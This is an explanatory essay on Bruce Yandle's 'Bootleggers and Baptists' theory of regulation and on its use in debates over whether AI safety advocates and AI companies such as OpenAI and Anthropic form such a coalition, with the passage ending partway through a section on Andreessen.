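# The "Baptists and bootleggers" model applied to AI safety advocates and AI companies

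## The model: two groups, two motives, one rule

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a model of how regulation comes about and why it lasts, named by the American economist Bruce Yandle in 1983. In his account, a lasting rule tends to have support both from people who think it is right and from businesses that expect to profit from it. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptist churches backed those laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal sellers had to close for the day.

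Since 2023, investors, economists and commentators have applied the model to artificial intelligence, casting people who warn of catastrophic harm from AI as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. A Baptist here is any group that publicly supports a rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and a bootlegger is any business that supports the same rule because it expects to profit from it. Neither word is an insult, and a bootlegger need not break any law.

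### What Yandle saw in Washington

Yandle arrived at the idea by puzzling over wasteful federal rules. In 1976 he took leave from Clemson University to join the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls that he came believing, like many academic economists, that regulators chose wasteful rules out of ignorance and that a little instruction in supply and demand would save billions. Among his many examples was a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction far more cheaply.

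Many of the regulators turned out to know a good deal of economics. Yandle was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he and his colleagues would succeed in abolishing them. He went back to Clemson unable to explain this.

He responded by changing two assumptions. First, he assumed that regulators try to minimise their own costs rather than the costs of regulation to society. A uniform rule leaves an official fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce, and causes less trouble with legislators who have local industries to look after. Second, he concluded that firms and unions want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses. A carefully drafted rule can do that while the public sees only its public-interest purpose.

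The Sunday story takes up only a few sentences of the 1983 article. Bootleggers support Sunday closing laws that shut bars and liquor stores, Baptists lobby for the same laws, both gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) includes a tribute by Richard McKenzie, a former Clemson colleague, who was disappointed to find so little of the story when he reread the article. He thought he must have picked up the details over coffee with Yandle, who grew up in Georgia hearing people talk of bootleggers who backed the churches' campaigns against legal sales.

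Much more of the article deals with why rules are hard to remove. Yandle argues that a rule is the product of a costly political exchange, so repeal hurts everyone who gained from it. He says several things can still upset the balance: new technology that makes the old protection worthless (microwave and satellite links undid the case for AT&T's telephone monopoly), population movements, unexpected changes in the price of labour or fuel, new information that shows voters what a rule costs them, and changes inside agencies and congressional committees. Rules in this model can therefore last a long time without being permanent. The article ends by noting that saloons still exist and are usually open on Sundays.

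### The restatement of 1999

Yandle's theory, as summarized in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), is that durable social regulation (rules on matters such as health, safety and the environment) evolves when two very different groups both demand it. The Baptists supply a moral message that politicians can use in public to justify the regulation. The bootleggers are less visible and spend part of the profit they expect from the regulation on politics.

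Yandle added that the details of a rule usually win over the bootleggers, while the Baptists may care mostly about the principle. A Baptist might well support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but a bootlegger would want to ban only legal *selling*, since a drinking ban would cut his own sales. To find out whether a rule has bootleggers behind it, then, one has to read its clauses and ask who could accept each. Yandle applies the same reasoning to pollution rules. A firm that holds the patent on a cleaning device will prefer a rule that requires the device to one that sets a target and lets competitors find a cheaper way to meet it.

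Bootleggers can also rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement, and a rule protects a business only while somebody enforces it. Environmental groups, for example, find it easier to sue over a technical violation of a statute than to prove damages under common law, and suing over violations also protects the firms that the statute favours.

The boldest claim in the 1999 article is that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough on its own to pass a rule. "It takes both," Yandle writes. The claim would be wrong if a rule passed on moral feeling with nobody profiting, or on money with nobody making a moral argument for it.

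The profit often comes from what economists call raising rivals' costs. A business can gain from a rule, even one that raises its own costs, because the rule burdens its competitors more. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how much the market price rises compared with its own costs. The usual winner is an incumbent, meaning a company already established in the market, and the usual loser is a company trying to enter. Economists call the resulting profit above the competitive level a rent. Yandle's example is the Kyoto climate protocol of 1997. Trade in carbon credits would have let American firms meet their targets cheaply by paying for reductions elsewhere. The European Union's leaders objected to that saving, so Yandle classed the EU as a bootlegger. He was stretching the term, since the EU is not a business.

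### Stigler, Peltzman and a footnote

Economists had theories of self-interested regulation well before 1983. The oldest is regulatory capture, the idea that a regulated industry steers its rules or its regulator to its own advantage. George Stigler found this too vague in a 1971 paper. In Yandle's summary, Stigler's point is that many interest groups seek to capture the regulator, so a useful theory has to predict which of them will succeed. The economist Adam C. Smith, Yandle's later co-author, draws on this line of work for an answer. His *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS to Cartelize the Health Care Industry* (2015) argues that groups with a large stake in a law are better informed and better motivated than everyone else. Each member of the public loses only a little, so has little reason to follow the details.

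Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976 by pointing out that no interest group gets everything it wants, because politicians also need votes and must balance competing demands. Regulation therefore also serves some of the public interest. If Peltzman is right, politics ordinarily produces rules that give an industry some shelter and the public some protection, so a company's gain from a law does not prove that the law failed.

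Yandle described his own contribution as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. Their theories concern which interests win, and his adds a reason why public-interest rhetoric matters to the winners. In the volume that Boudreaux and Meiners edited, Peter Boettke and J. R. Clark value the model because analysts who use it don't have to choose between interests and ideas as the force behind regulation. That flexibility also makes the model harder to test, since a rule may combine the two in any proportion.

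### The scrubber rule

Yandle's best illustration is the federal Clean Air Act of 1977. It required all new coal-fired power stations, even those burning clean coal, to install costly scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases.

The last condition matters because eastern coal was high in sulphur and western coal was low in it. A power company could have cut its emissions by buying western coal, but it had much less reason to do so once it had to install a scrubber. Groups tied to eastern coal celebrated the statute, as did most environmental groups. Yandle's list of losers includes western coal miners, electricity consumers and, in some cases, people who wanted clean air. Because the requirement applied to new stations, a company could also save money by keeping an old one running.

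From cases like this he drew up a list of clues that bootleggers and Baptists are at work:

- standards that prescribe a technology or specification, where the law could have set a result to achieve;
- stricter requirements for new and expanding plants than for existing ones;
- grandfather clauses, which exempt those already in business;
- special review procedures for newcomers.

These are only clues. A legislature may spare old plants simply because refitting them costs more than building a new one properly, and some bootlegger victories show none of these signs. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared, and it earned $86.6 million in the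 first quarter of 1992, up 81% on the year before. The restrictions simply limited output, which favoured companies that still had trees to cut.

### Four ways the groups can be connected

The model as described so far does not require the two groups to speak to each other. Art Carden, reviewing Smith and Yandle's 2014 book for the Independent Institute, stresses that Smith and Yandle do not claim literal Baptists and literal bootleggers ever worked together; it is enough that both supported the same policy. The book sorts the possible connections between the groups into four patterns, which the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarizes.

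In the *covert* pattern, a business adopts the Baptists' rhetoric. Yandle described a case in 1999 in which, as he put it, "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes". While members of Congress from oil-producing areas were challenging a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association, which had never been an environmental group, marked Earth Day 1998 by promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. The subsidy survived.

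In the *noncooperative* pattern, the two groups pursue the same rule separately. In the spotted owl case, for example, environmentalists campaigned for the bird while Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, instead describes the pattern as a split inside one group, after which one faction joins the other group, as when firms with a new technology side with campaigners against firms with an old one. "Noncooperative" is an odd name for this version, because the faction and the group it joins are allies.

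In the *cooperative* pattern bootleggers support Baptist groups directly. While Congress was debating the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, the retailer Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favoured the reform, and signed a joint letter with it and a trade union. Carden notes that the law might have raised the costs of Walmart's rivals. Econlib (2014) discusses a murkier case from Alabama, in which $100,000 went to a group once called Citizens Against a Legalized Lottery, and suggests that casino owners were helping, perhaps indirectly, to pay for a moral campaign against their competition. (The economist J. F. Shogren published a mathematical model of such subsidies in 1990.)

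In the *coordinated* pattern, a politician or agency assembles the coalition. Yandle and colleagues call such organisers "televangelists", and their example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the attorneys general of 46 states brought the parties together. Smith sees the same pattern in the Affordable Care Act, for which the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services brought together drug companies, doctors, unions and consumer groups. Some businesses joined partly out of fear, after the president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that anyone who stayed out would become a target. The insurers had expected millions of compulsory customers, but Smith judges that they fared badly and treats them as proof that bootleggers can lose.

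Sloboda classifies the same health law as cooperative. Smith's reading deserves more weight because he helped devise the categories, but the disagreement is understandable. One law can involve donations, a president acting as broker and companies acting on their own. In such cases, the four patterns describe parts of a campaign better than the whole.

### Arkansas, where the metaphor is nearly literal

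The most detailed test of the model comes from elections about alcohol. In Arkansas each county can decide by popular vote whether to allow alcohol sales, and many are "dry". Since 1993 a vote has required signatures from 38% of the county's registered voters. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* (*Public Choice*, 2021), by the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, uses the reports that campaign committees must file with the state's ethics commission, along with local news stories and church newsletters.

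A petition to legalise alcohol sales needs signatures from 38% of all registered voters. Turnout in these counties rarely passes 50%, so a petition that reaches the ballot has practically won. Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*, counts at least 21 attempts to legalise sales since 1993. Ten gathered enough signatures to reach the ballot, and all ten passed. Opponents therefore have to stop a petition before the vote, usually by challenging signatures in court, which requires lawyers.

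Liquor stores in counties where sales are already legal have a reason to fund campaigns to keep neighbouring counties dry. Horpedahl's article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* reports that in Sharp County, Arkansas, in 2008, a church-backed committee raised a little over $18,000, while a committee funded by liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri line raised about $56,000. Together, the two committees spent 94.5% of their money on legal fees. Both sued, the courts merged the suits, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out enough petition signatures to keep the question of legalizing sales off the ballot. A member of the church group insisted that it would never have taken alcohol money, and Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt this.

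Four years later the petitioners tried again, and for reasons that Horpedahl could not establish the liquor stores stayed out. The churches raised about $11,000 on their own, spent more than three quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost. The sums varied widely from one county to the next:

| County and year | What opponents of legal sales raised or spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
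| Marion, 2006 | under $2,000, from individual donors | legalised |
| Sharp, 2008 | about $56,000 from the alcohol trade, about $18,000 from the church side | kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | about $11,000, all from churches | legalised |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 from liquor stores | kept off the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 from liquor stores | kept off the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 from the liquor-store side | legalised |

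Saline is the exception, and money explains it too: supporters of legal sales raised over $700,000 there, most of it from Walmart.

The churches mostly gave the opposition a public face rather than money. In Craighead County the liquor stores paid for all the registered opposition, but the local television station interviewed the director of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious organisation, who called the signature gatherers greedy. The station did not mention the stores. The coalition also sent out statistics for ministers to give to their congregations. In Newton County a pastor announced that his church would post the names of everyone who signed the petition, ostensibly so that people could check for forgeries. Open alliances were rare, but one pastor in the city of Jacksonville teamed up with nearby liquor stores after he failed to raise funds from churches, and told a local newspaper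 so.

A statewide vote in 2014 followed the same pattern. The Los Angeles Times (2014) quotes a board member of the campaign for legal sales who complained that much of the opposition's money came from liquor stores. He was a partisan, but his complaint is consistent with the county filings.

Horpedahl concludes that the evidence strongly supports Yandle, but it supports one half of the claim that "it takes both" much better than the other. Churches that campaigned without liquor-store money usually lost, and the contrast between 2008 and 2012 in Sharp County is about as close to a controlled comparison as politics offers. The evidence that the stores needed the churches is much weaker. Wherever liquor stores paid, Horpedahl could nearly always find a church taking part, so he had almost no cases that could show whether the stores would have failed alone. Their lawyers might have won without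 church support. The stores also chose where to spend, and they may have chosen counties where they already expected to win.

### How far the evidence goes

Beyond Arkansas, the support is mostly a large collection of cases. Boudreaux and Meiners report more than 5,000 references to the theory on Google Scholar, while Horpedahl, who counts only citations of the 1983 article, gives a little over 300. These counts measure how useful people find the idea, not how often it is true. A proper test would take a set of rules chosen in advance, including rules that failed or lapsed, and check whether those with both kinds of supporter did better. Nobody appears to have done this on any scale. Susan Dudley (2018), a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, comes closer than most to a general verdict in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, where she judges the phenomenon universal.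 She adds that the winning moral arguments change with the administration, and that companies which favour less regulation in general often resist the repeal of particular rules. Her account is informed testimony, based on her own experience in government.

There are counterexamples. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, points to state laws against "price gouging", or charging very high prices after a natural disaster. Local merchants are more likely to lose than gain from these laws, and no organised moral group has to campaign for them, because politicians know that angry voters will punish anyone who opposes the laws. Lee is responding to Smith and Yandle's remark that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze". Smith and Yandle's 2014 book also includes a case that is difficult for the model, the 2008 bank rescue, which it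 describes as the work of a bootlegger without a Baptist. Carden doubts this description, having met pensioners who defended the rescue by saying they could not have got through a deep recession.

His objection is reasonable. If a few worried pensioners count as Baptists, almost any law has some. Smith and Yandle come close to granting this when they conclude that we are all "a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*). A model that fits everything explains little about any one case. The people who developed it are also mostly sceptics of regulation, writing for institutes that share their view, which may have led them to look for bootleggers behind rules more often than behind the campaigns to stop them. Horpedahl's filings are valuable partly because they show the money on both sides.

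### Four questions about AI

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that campaign for measures against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Whether Yandle's model describes AI safety advocates and AI companies depends on the answers to four questions. The first is who makes the moral case for a given rule, and whether those people would want it if no company gained. The second is who profits, which depends on the rule's clauses and on each company's compliance costs compared with its rivals'. The third is whether the two groups are linked by money, a political broker, or only a shared aim. The fourth is what rule results, if any, and whether it resembles the scrubber law in burdening newcomers and sparing existing companies.

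## How the model entered the AI debate

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought the model to a wide public in the AI debate. He published a long essay on his firm's website on 6 June 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency to license AI systems. Most of the essay is a case for optimism about AI, but one section is headed "The Baptists And Bootleggers Of AI".

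### Andreessen's version

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source AI.

Andreessen takes his example from national Prohibition in the 1920s, where Yandle used Sunday closing laws. The change of example matters little, but his account of the outcome differs more. In Yandle's Sunday example, both groups get the law they wanted. Andreessen claims that the bootleggers win and that the Baptists, whom he calls "naive ideologues", end up wondering what went wrong. Yandle's scrubber case only hints at this outcome. Andreessen used a theory about why rules last to predict that they will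 fail their most sincere supporters.

His only evidence for the prediction is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. In his telling, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger than in 2008. The law did not necessarily cause that growth. Banks also grow by buying failing rivals, as several did during the crisis, and judging the law's effect would require an estimate of how large they would have become without it. A single case cannot establish who usually wins, and in Smith's account of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurers lost.

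Andreessen also blurs the two roles. He suggests that anyone at a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule, but a researcher with a grant to study AI risk profits from public concern, and might lose the grant if a good law settled the matter. If a salary were enough to make someone a bootlegger, the paid staff of temperance societies would have been bootleggers too. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links to a supposed example and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern.

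Andreessen grants that the Baptists may be right, and that identifying people and questioning their motives is not enough. He therefore argues separately that AI will not decide to kill anyone, because it is a computer program without the drives that evolution gave to animals. His argument about motives is independent of his argument about danger, since a regulation could enrich OpenAI and still reduce a real danger.

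The essay's closing plan would let large AI companies build as fast as they like but would not protect them from competitors. Start-ups would compete without protection or subsidy, and open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers. Andreessen's firm makes money when start-ups succeed, and he ends the essay by promising that he and the firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. Ten days later, a16z promoted the essay with a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen argued that the free market should decide AI's future. Jacobs objected that Andreessen questioned the motives of AI's critics but never his own, although he would grow much richer if his vision came true.

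### Two interviews in the summer of 2023

Interviewers soon raised the same point with him. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded in June 2023, the newsletter's author Ben Thompson opened by saying that he usually avoids venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk their book", meaning to argue for whatever they have invested in. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow". He said he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. Later, he attributed his firm's political influence to its being "a hundred percent" on the side of start-ups.

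Andreessen returned to the bootlegger argument in July on *Bio Eats World*, a podcast that a16z sponsors, in an interview with one of the firm's partners. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports his claim that big companies want "a government-protected cartel". He said that a company would then need fleets of lawyers, policy staff, recruits from government and compliance checklists to be in the AI business. He added that the lobbying aims to protect large companies against open source as well as start-ups, and that policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open-source AI.

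A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which big companies Andreessen meant. Without names, nobody could check who had lobbied for which clause. Confino also noted that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which that same month released the parameters of its Llama 2 model for others to run and alter. Meta was as large as the companies he was accusing, yet a law against open models would have hurt it, so an AI law would not necessarily help big companies and hurt small ones.

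OpenAI's lobbying in Europe raised a different difficulty. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that applies the model to AI by name. Its writer thinks the industry is lobbying for stricter regulation, as the model predicts, but recalls that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep GPT out of the "high risk" class, which carries strict legal duties. A defender of the model could reply that Yandle's bootlegger also wanted a limited rule, one that banned selling alcohol but not drinking it. But if supporting a rule and resisting its strict version both count as bootlegging, no behaviour could clear a company. The charge is useful only if it predicts which clauses a company will back. If a company backed a clause that cost it more than its rivals, that would be evidence against the charge.

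### Yandle on Altman

Yandle applied his own theory to AI a year after the Senate hearing. His article, *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), appeared in the June issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, and the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024) had already quoted it in May. The article's print subtitle refers to Baptists who are also bootleggers, and Yandle describes Altman as both.

Altman's warnings supply the moral appeal. He had compared ChatGPT to the printing press and signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle writes that Altman's appeal may be altruistic, but "who can know?" Altman is also a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps set its competitors' standards in a sheltered market keeps its first-mover advantage. Yandle treats Microsoft and Google as followers who liked the idea of a cosy cartel. Microsoft's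 president, Brad Smith, had compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI "too important not to regulate".

Casting Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger weakens the theory. Yandle still requires two interest groups in the Reason article, and a company that supplies its own moral argument is only one. Such a company fits the covert pattern, which leaves out the academic scientists who signed the extinction statement alongside Altman. They fit the Baptist role better than he does because many of them had no AI product to protect.

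Yandle's forecast is more original than his choice of who counts as Baptists and bootleggers. He argues that for most of the twentieth century, such coalitions led to long studies and hearings, then to lasting rules that might be out of date by the time they took effect. Generative AI makes information easy to obtain, and he thinks this favours "ongoing, never-ending governance processes" in which AI companies, citizen groups, scientists and officials meet continually. His examples are the European Union's AI Office and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies explore new products together with regulators. A company in a sandbox can learn what its competitors are developing while officials look on. Yandle fears that the participants will behave like a cartel, and that major new products will then come only from firms and countries that stay outside.

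This fear has made him more favourable to a kind of regulation he had criticised for forty years. He now points out that under fixed commands, AI companies could at least respond to market incentives inside the guardrails, without having to cooperate with regulators and their own competitors. He also does not expect that cooperation to last forever. Elizabeth I of England gave printing rights to a member of the printers' guild to control what people published, but she still lost control of printing.

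In 2024 he had little evidence beyond the companies' statements and governments' first plans. He also cites a count of about 1,200 AI activities at 20 federal agencies, but the count measures the government's use of AI, not its regulation of AI.

Events in 2026 partly matched Yandle's forecast. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Officials and a company were bargaining case by case, as Yandle expected, but the government had started the process and the company was its target. A proposal that summer from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer to the forecast. He suggested a self-regulatory body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory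 Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

Yandle had no evident commercial stake in the matter. Reason lists him as an adjunct professor at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and a former executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. But he had a theory to defend and was writing for readers who already distrusted regulation.

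### R Street: competition as the motive

Neither Andreessen nor Yandle explained at any length why companies that were already doing well would want the government's protection. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, offered an explanation in an article online by April 2026. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It considers many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and thinks it unfair to accuse them of seeking regulatory capture. Some people in the industry may share their concerns. But R Street thinks the effect is the same whatever their motives, because the rules will cost small firms and newcomers more than established companies.

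R Street describes the process in stages. Advocates reach lawmakers who know little about a new technology and, through repeated contact, establish which problems and framings deserve attention. Public opinion helps them. A Pew poll found that 57% of Americans rate AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rate its benefits as high. Lawmakers then need technical help to write the rules, which the companies can provide. A company can use that position to define the legal categories of developer and user so that the burden falls on somebody else. It also has political contacts that most small firms lack, and entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have nobody to represent them.

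According to R Street, the motive is competition. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, showed that a newcomer could still disrupt the market. A company that keeps losing its lead has reason to seek government protection from competitors. R Street adds that companies also get involved in politics early because they expect harsher laws if they stay out, though it considers this motive probably less important.

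R Street treats both motives as capture, though they should lead to different lobbying. A company that wants to burden its rivals should lobby for rules they will struggle to meet, while one that fears a harsh law should lobby to soften it. R Street's figures on prices and market leadership support the claim that AI companies face strong competition and would therefore benefit from protection, but they are not evidence that any company obtained a particular clause. R Street is suitably cautious in concluding that capture "may be a rational strategy" for established firms.

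R Street's remedy is private governance, in which competing private bodies write and enforce standards. It cites insurers that have begun to cover AI risks, credit-rating agencies as a precedent, and voluntary groups such as the Partnership on AI. R Street argues that a private body that gives false assurances should lose its reputation and then its customers, whereas a captured public regulator may carry on. Credit-rating agencies are a poor precedent, because they take fees from the issuers they rate and gave top marks to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis, yet the same few agencies still dominate the business. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, so incumbents could influence private standards as well as public ones. R Street has no AI product to sell, but its general outlook already favoured the remedy it drew from the model.

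### The looser charge of regulatory capture

Accusations of regulatory capture have spread much more widely than Yandle's model. They are simpler to make, because the accuser needs only a company that stands to gain and a government that might help it, and does not have to identify the Baptists or explain why legislators would listen to them. Strictly speaking, capture also requires a rule or regulator that the industry has bent against the public interest, but most accusers of AI companies have described only companies asking for regulation. Writers at the libertarian Mises Institute, for example, asked why private firms would ever want cumbersome regulation and answered that the reason was cronyism.

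In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Like Andreessen, Sacks came from venture capital, having co-founded the firm Craft Ventures. He was also defending an administration that wanted fewer state rules on AI.

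Anthropic remained the main target in 2026. In June The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* focused on one sentence in a New York Times op-ed by Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses. They wanted Congress to mandate audits of AI developers' safety claims by independent experts under government oversight, and The Dossier called their sentence "the whole game". Yandle would recognise the method of looking for the clause that would make a company money, but the op-ed came from two former officials, while The Dossier accused Anthropic. Whether Anthropic would gain from compulsory audits depends on whether smaller rivals would have to buy them too. Reason took up the theme later that month in *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

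Conservative writers who feared regulatory capture disagreed about how to prevent it. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* warns of capture by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets" and recommends that the industry regulate itself, though it admits that this would require competing companies to collaborate. On 18 September 2026, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* attacked a very similar arrangement as a form of capture, and told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

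People on the left used the charge to argue for more public control. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wrote in The New Republic that Trump was a fool to think AI needed no regulation, and that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete". They want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, encourage competition and protect personal data. Andreessen and R Street were similarly suspicious of the companies but had drawn the opposite conclusion. Yandle's model explains how a rule gathers support, and it is compatible with either remedy.

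*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published by Malone News in September 2026, came close to reproducing the model without naming it. It compared AI companies with the Chicago meatpackers of 1906. The novelist Upton Sinclair had shocked the public with *The Jungle*, and Congress passed a federal meat inspection law within months. The big packers did not oppose inspection, which had helped them sell to Europe since 1891. They fought over who would pay for it and won, so taxpayers kept funding the inspectors while smaller competitors had to meet federal requirements. Sinclair fits the Baptist role well, although he had hoped to help the workers and the book led to better meat instead. The parallel with AI is weaker on cost, since nobody has yet promised AI companies that taxpayers will pay for their audits.

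The other was The Dossier, whose article *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* divided its opponents into "true believers", many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a corporate group led by Anthropic. It accepted that most of them were sincere, but accused both camps of hostility to open-source developers and small AI companies. These camps correspond to Yandle's two groups, except that Yandle's groups need to agree only on the rule, while The Dossier said both camps wanted the right people, meaning themselves, to control AI.

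### After the companies asked for binding rules

According to Malone News, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay on 9 September 2026 calling for mandatory national regulation of AI safety and endorsing four bills then pending in California. Critics making the charge could now point to specific bills and a company that publicly supported them, whereas in 2023 Andreessen had attacked unnamed companies over laws that hardly existed.

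Anthropic's legislative aims became just as specific when its own draft federal bill leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz, who favours strict safety measures, doubted that passing it would be clearly better than passing nothing. His complaint fits the pattern Andreessen predicted in 2023, in which a Baptist finds that the company gained more from a bill than he did. But Mowshowitz raised it while the bill was still a draft and there was time to object.

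Critics also suggested other ways the companies might gain from their warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and their wish to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporters that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The warnings could bring a company a higher share price or a distracted press even if no law passed, so neither gain makes it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because his bootlegger profits from the regulation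 itself.

The fullest rebuttal came in October from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) rejects several stories in which the companies warn of disaster for gain, and calls regulatory capture the most popular of them. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

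Alexander's evidence is strong against the covert pattern but much weaker against Yandle's usual one. Independent researchers who fear AI are exactly the Baptists the model describes, and a company could still profit from the law they want, even if they are sincere. Alexander and the accusers are partly arguing about different claims, since he is defending the warning and they are mostly attacking the rules that might follow from it.

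Some safety advocates had meanwhile joined the attack on the companies. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement that Altman signed in 2023. On 18 November it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the systems the company warns about.

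## What the model says about sincerity

The Center for AI Safety's attack on Anthropic in November 2026 counts against the view that safety advocates and AI companies are running a scheme together, but it is consistent with Yandle's model, which never required a scheme. Commentators who apply the model to AI tend to draw one of four conclusions: that the advocates are insincere, that they conspire with the companies, that the companies have fooled them, or that the danger is invented. Yandle's writing does not support any of these as a general rule.

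### Whether the advocates mean it

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air, makes the case for insincerity in its strongest form. It responds to an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for AI legislation, and it warns readers that however cynical they are, "you are not cynical enough". It argues that even the kindest people are self-interested at some level, so one should look for the interests behind any proposal. Yandle reasons about businesses in much the same way. But because this premise applies to everyone, it cannot distinguish liars from honest people, and it is no evidence that Amodei or his allies disbelieve their own warnings.

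Yandle wrote in 1983 that regulatory bargains succeed best where there is "an overarching public concern to be addressed (like the problem of alcohol)". The Baptists in his example were worried about something real. Smith and Yandle's 2014 definition, quoted in a Carolina Journal review, is looser. Their Baptists act from "an avowed higher moral purpose or desire to serve the public interest", and the word "avowed" allows for a group that only professes its purpose.

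Even an insincere moral argument depends on other people believing it. A politician gains from a moral appeal only if enough voters share the concern, and a company that adopts moral language relies on credibility that sincere people built up. If nobody in Georgia had minded drunkenness, a bootlegger who preached against it would have persuaded no one.

One person can also have both moral and financial motives, as Yandle allowed when he cast Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger. Yandle could leave open whether Altman was sincere because OpenAI stood to gain from the rules either way. The R Street Institute similarly says that companies' alliances with their critics "need not be cynical", since some people in an industry want to reduce the harm it does.

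### How Andreessen came to question motives

Andreessen's essay shows how a writer can go from using the model to attacking people. At first, he attributes to "a cynic" the suggestion that some of the Baptists are paid to attack AI, and he promises to consider the arguments on their merits.

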